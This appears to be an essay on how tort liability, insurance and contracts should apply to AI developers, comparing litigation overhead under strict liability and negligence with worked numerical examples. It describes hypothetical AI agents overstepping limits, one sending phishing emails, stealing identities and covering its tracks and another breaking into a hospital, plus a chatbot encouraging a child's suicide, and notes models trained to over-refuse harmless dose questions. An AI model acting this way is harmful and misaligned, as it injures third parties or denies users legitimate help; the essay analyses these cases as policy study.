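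In an earlier proposal, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball imagines AI systems negotiating a contract for each commercial use of an agent, with AI actuaries pricing the risk. A florist would get more generous terms than a hospital. Participating developers would receive a shield against tort claims, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. Ball says this probably would not cover catastrophic risks.

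Negotiation between AI systems could be very cheap, but negotiation is not a large part of what tort claims cost now. Whoever promised to cover the losses would still have to hold reserves, handle claims and earn a return, so contracts would not remove the insurers' part of the overhead. Someone would also still have to find out how an injury happened. If the developer and the user had agreed to compensate third parties, the stroke patient might be paid without a lawsuit, but she would have had no say in the amount.

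The R Street Institute favours industry standards, voluntary certification, model contracts and quick redress for common disputes, with courts reserved for egregious misconduct and for enforcing established standards. It gives no costs for any of these. The nearest evidence is the 15 to 20 percent overhead of the no-fault schemes for vaccine and workplace injuries. Quick redress might come close to that overhead when, for example, an AI agent overcharges a customer, because the company's records would settle most of the facts. The stroke patient does not have that kind of claim. The institute accepts that some liability is necessary when defective systems cause tangible injuries, so her case would probably go to court, with the usual costs.

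### Cheaper lawsuits instead of fewer

A commenter on Hyperdimensional replied in detail to Ball's contract proposal. He is probably Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law, since another commenter calls him Cullen. He points out that a bystander has no contract with the developer and no duty to sign one. The terms she would accept depend on what tort law would give her if she refused. If a careless developer is not held liable, the bystander bears the loss, although the developer could more easily have prevented it.

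The commenter takes the argument about litigation costs more seriously but says that it "cuts both ways", because the same costs make it harder for victims to sue. A lawyer working for a third of the award would turn down a $200,000 claim if it cost $100,000 to prove that an AI agent had caused the injury. The developer would pay nothing, and the case would never appear in the overhead figures. He proposes making litigation cheaper, partly with AI lawyers, and leaving negligent developers liable.

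Ball answered that harm to uninvolved bystanders is probably rare and that contracts can help with some of it. He also questioned whether liability makes companies more careful at all. Another commenter, whose position matches Weil's, was willing to leave harm to users to contract law but pressed Ball on cases where the user could not have foreseen the harm to a third party, as in the hospital case, and on misuse by people too poor to pay damages. Ball's contracts help least in those cases, because the victim has agreed to nothing and the user may have no money or may not be at fault.

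Cheaper litigation would reduce the overhead on each claim, but it might not reduce total spending, because lawyers could afford to take cases they now turn down. Some of those would be good claims that currently go unpaid, and others would be weak claims that developers settle to avoid the expense of a defence. Cheaper litigation also would not address Ball's objections about misuse and inexpert juries.

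## Would strict or insured liability for AI be worth its overhead?

Defenders of liability reply that the cost objection ignores deterrence. Developers are deterred by the amount they expect to pay, regardless of how much of it victims keep. Studies of tort spending cover only the cases in which deterrence failed, because an injury that never happens produces no claim.

The reply is right about incentives, but every claim that still arises incurs overhead. Liability is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the precautions plus the overhead on those claims.

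### A worked example

Suppose an AI product will cause harm of 100 if its developer does nothing, and a precaution costing 10 would reduce the harm to *r*. Without liability, the developer skips the precaution and the total cost is 100. With liability, it takes the precaution and pays *r* in damages. If each dollar of damages brings *k* dollars of overhead, liability lowers the total cost when

10 + *r*(1 + *k*) < 100.

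The 2020 data from McKnight and colleagues give rough values for *k*. In insured commercial liability, legal costs on both sides and the cost of risk transfer came to $52.9 billion and damages to $60.1 billion, so *k* is 0.88. For self-insured firms, legal costs were $51.8 billion and damages $107.1 billion, so *k* is 0.48. Both values include claimants' lawyers' fees, even though these come out of the damages, because the lawyers' work uses up resources.

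| Harm left after the precaution | Total without liability | Total, self-insured | Total, insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 69 | 85 |
| 60 | 100 | 99 | 123 |

The precaution has to prevent about 39 percent of the harm to justify self-insured liability and 52 percent to justify insured liability.

The 99 is too close to settle the question. It leaves out what self-insured firms spend on administration, and adding two cents per dollar of damages would reverse the result. The insured totals look worse than they should, because part of the premium, the insurer's margin, pays for protection from risk. That protection benefits a startup that could not survive a large claim and the people it might injure.

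The example also assumes that every victim recovers their full loss and that AI claims cost no more to handle than the average commercial claim. Early AI claims will probably cost more. If overhead were $2 per dollar of damages, the precaution would have to prevent 70 percent of the harm.

These results depend most on the assumption that the developer would not have taken the precaution without liability. If its customers had insisted on the precaution, the total without liability would be 50 in the first row, and liability would raise it to 69 or 85. This illustrates Polinsky and Shavell's case against product liability, which is much weaker when the victims are strangers rather than customers.

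A regulator could order the same precaution, but it would have to check on developers whether or not they had hurt anyone, while a court investigates only after an injury. If one developer in 50 causes an injury each year, courts would conduct one inquiry for every 50 annual audits. Each court inquiry costs more because both sides hire experts, and a regulator can save money with spot checks. Even so, audits are not obviously cheaper overall.

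### Too few lawsuits and too many

Victims will not reliably bring the lawsuits that are worth their cost to society, because each victim compares her own legal costs with her damages. She has no reason to count what the developer will spend or how the threat of being sued affects other developers.

Suppose an AI agent has a 10 percent chance of costing someone $1,000, and a $10 precaution would cut that chance to 1 percent. A suit would cost the claimant $3,000 and the developer $2,000. Nobody would spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so the developer skips the precaution. A credible threat of a suit would have prevented $90 of expected harm, for $10 of precaution and $50 of expected legal costs. If instead the loss were $10,000 and no precaution worked, victims would sue, and each case would cost $5,000 without preventing any harm.

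When people do sue, overhead is a reason to charge developers more, although critics cite it as a reason to charge them less. An injury costs society the harm plus everyone's legal and insurance costs, but the developer doesn't pay the claimant's lawyer on top of the damages. On the 2020 figures for insured firms, the developer would pay about $1.60 for every dollar of damages, while the total cost would be $1.88.

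### Does strict liability make claims cheaper?

Economists' standard argument for strict liability largely leaves out running costs. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules assuming that the legal system costs nothing to operate. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should also apply strict liability to common dangerous activities, such as hunting and construction, because it generally controls risk better.

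Theory doesn't show whether strict liability or negligence is cheaper once litigation costs are included. Strict liability removes the dispute over whether the defendant took enough care, so each claim should cost less and settle more easily. But it also makes more claims worth bringing, including those that people now drop when they learn the defendant was probably careful. If strict liability cut the cost of a claim by 40 percent, total spending would still rise if the number of claims grew by more than two-thirds.

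Under strict liability, courts may still have to settle some disputes over care. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design. In one example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under the bill, the victims could hold the developer liable without identifying a precaution it had missed. They would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. That works well for identity theft, but if the agent had given bad medical advice, the court would have to ask whether a careful human would have given it.

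In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers. He points out that judges often require less proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. Under strict liability, he expects them either to keep weighing fault without admitting it or, more speculatively, to dismiss more cases for weak evidence of causation. Claimants might then spend some of the money they saved by not having to prove carelessness on proving causation.

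Ramakrishnan would cut the cost of proving carelessness without abandoning negligence. If a chatbot encourages a child to kill himself, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that alone, without expert testimony. A stronger version would make the developer prove it had been careful. Either version would help the stroke patient, since an agent that breaks into a hospital to make money has plainly malfunctioned. The developer would still hire experts to defend itself, so most of the saving would be hers.

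Disputes over care also produce information. Ramakrishnan cites research in which private lawsuits helped start car recalls. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI says its testing was thorough. Strict liability would give lawyers less reason to investigate how careful a company was, although they would still want that evidence to win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan does not think this justifies making victims prove more than they need to, but some of the overhead does go toward producing information that is useful to other people.

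### The benefits that developers don't collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause even though they collect only part of the benefit. His example is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, it will train the model to refuse far too often. Weil would subsidize developers for the benefits they don't collect. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to block each risky answer, and that nobody could administer a subsidy for each useful answer.

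His argument is persuasive for information and tools that people can misuse. It is much weaker for the hospital break-in, because we lose nothing of value by discouraging agents from breaking into hospitals.

He also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a dangerous model. A Pennsylvania court, for instance, has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts treated AI models the same way, Weil's case for strict liability would be somewhat weaker. But a trial over whether the benefits of a general-purpose model justified releasing it would cost far more than one over whether the developer skipped a test.

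### When the developer can't pay

Both rules work poorly when the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table compares what each programme would cost the developer under strict liability, when it can lose at most $5 billion, with what the programme would cost if someone had to pay for the whole harm.

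| Cost of safety programme | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Programme plus developer's expected loss | Programme plus full expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer picks the $10 million programme, although the $200 million one is by far the best for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would do better, since a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, but on his numbers it does only somewhat better. If courts accepted the $50 million programme as reasonable, the developer would choose it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If they required the $200 million programme, the developer would return to the cheapest one and risk bankruptcy.

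Compulsory insurance could fix this, but only if premiums depend on the developer's conduct. A fully insured developer whose premium tracked the remaining risk would face the costs in the last column and choose the $200 million programme. If its premium were flat, it would have no financial reason to spend even $10 million. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the risk.

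The insurer's margin is a minor problem here. At the 2020 average for insured firms, overhead on the $200 million of expected damages would be $176 million, raising the best programme's total to $576 million. Overhead would have to reach about $8 per dollar of expected damages before the total exceeded $2,010 million. Finding an insurer that can judge the programmes and pay $200 billion is a harder problem. In the 2024 interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that policies tended to top out around $10 billion.

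### Would insurers make developers safer?

Weil expects insurers to be more cautious than the developers they cover, but insurers have a mixed record in other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) collects cases in which insurers audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. In other cases they underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information.

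Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it did not fund the research. He finds that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, and much less with small risks and product accidents, where market pressure already helps. He therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement and would require cover only for catastrophes, from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own jointly. He would also stop a developer from using a captive, an insurer that it owns alone. Developers would then not have to pay an insurer's margin on routine claims, where insurance does little to improve safety. A single insurer could overcharge, but a mutual would return any surplus to its members.

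The nearest precedent is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of any larger accident, up to a limit. Pooling gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants, but it also spreads the cost of one operator's carelessness over all of them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims should receive that money quickly, but the harm could exceed the cap. An AI pool with the same design would leave the public bearing the worst risks, as it does now.

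Insurers are not moving towards such cover on their own. Trout describes a growing use of AI exclusions, and policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. He thinks a specialised insurer for these risks is unlikely to emerge without a legal requirement. Ramakrishnan thinks the risk is hard to insure because nobody can list all the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model, and a legal requirement would not change that.

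Strict or insured liability may be worth its overhead for some uses of AI but not others. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make strict liability depend on what risk remains after precautions, and on who can reduce and insure it. AI financial advice fails his test because a market crash hits all customers at once and the adviser cannot prevent it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also favour different rules for different harms, and argue that how much liability is reasonable depends partly on whether insurance is available.

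### Catastrophes and punitive damages

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability only for the largest harms. Its model bill would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, causes $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims could sue as a class, which spreads the cost of lawyers and experts over many claims. The threshold would keep routine claims, and their overhead, out of the scheme, but the parties could dispute whether a harm met it. The stroke patient, for example, would first have to show that shutting down one emergency department was a significant disruption. The bill's summary includes no insurance requirement, so a developer's incentive to prevent harm would still weaken once the harm exceeded its assets.

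Weil's punitive damages are meant to solve that problem, and they show why the claimant share is a poor measure of deterrence. In his drug trial example, participants receive $10 million for the harm they suffered and another $2 billion because the deployment risked a catastrophe. If each side spent $50 million on the case, overhead would be about five cents per dollar awarded, which would make the claim look unusually efficient, but $10 per dollar of harm to the participants. If the estimated 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe is right and the award persuades the next developer not to take the same risk, $100 million is a low price. If the estimate is badly wrong, the money may only have kept a useful product off the market.

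The two sides would also struggle to settle. If $2 billion is at stake and settling would save $100 million in legal costs, talks fail once the two sides' estimates of the claimants' chance of winning differ by more than five percentage points. Weil told Filan that juries need not be accurate as long as they are right on average. That may be enough to give the developer the right incentives, but unpredictable awards make cases harder to settle, which raises overhead.

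*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) considers sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Claimants would receive a smaller share, but the developer would pay just as much. The fund could help with companies' underinvestment in safety research, which happens because rivals can use the results for free. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) says liability cannot solve this problem. But if the fund's share came out before the lawyers' fees, fewer lawyers would take on these cases.

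### Cheaper lawyers

AI could change the cost of running the tort system. Insured commercial claims carry 88 cents of overhead per dollar of damages, of which about 49 cents goes to lawyers and 39 to insurers. If AI tools halved the legal costs and changed nothing else, overhead would fall to 64 cents. The precaution in the worked example would then have to prevent 45 percent of the harm instead of 52 percent.

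More people would also sue. If an AI lawyer could bring the case over the $1,000 loss for $500, the threat of a suit would become credible, and the developer would take its $10 precaution, preventing nine out of ten injuries. Where no precaution works, the AI lawyer would only add cases. Cheap drafting could also make each case longer, because a party could file another motion for almost nothing while the other side paid to answer it.

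The 2020 figures can't show which effect is larger, because they predate the wide use of chatbots for legal work. A rise in claims since then wouldn't answer the question either, without figures on how many injuries the threat of those claims had prevented.
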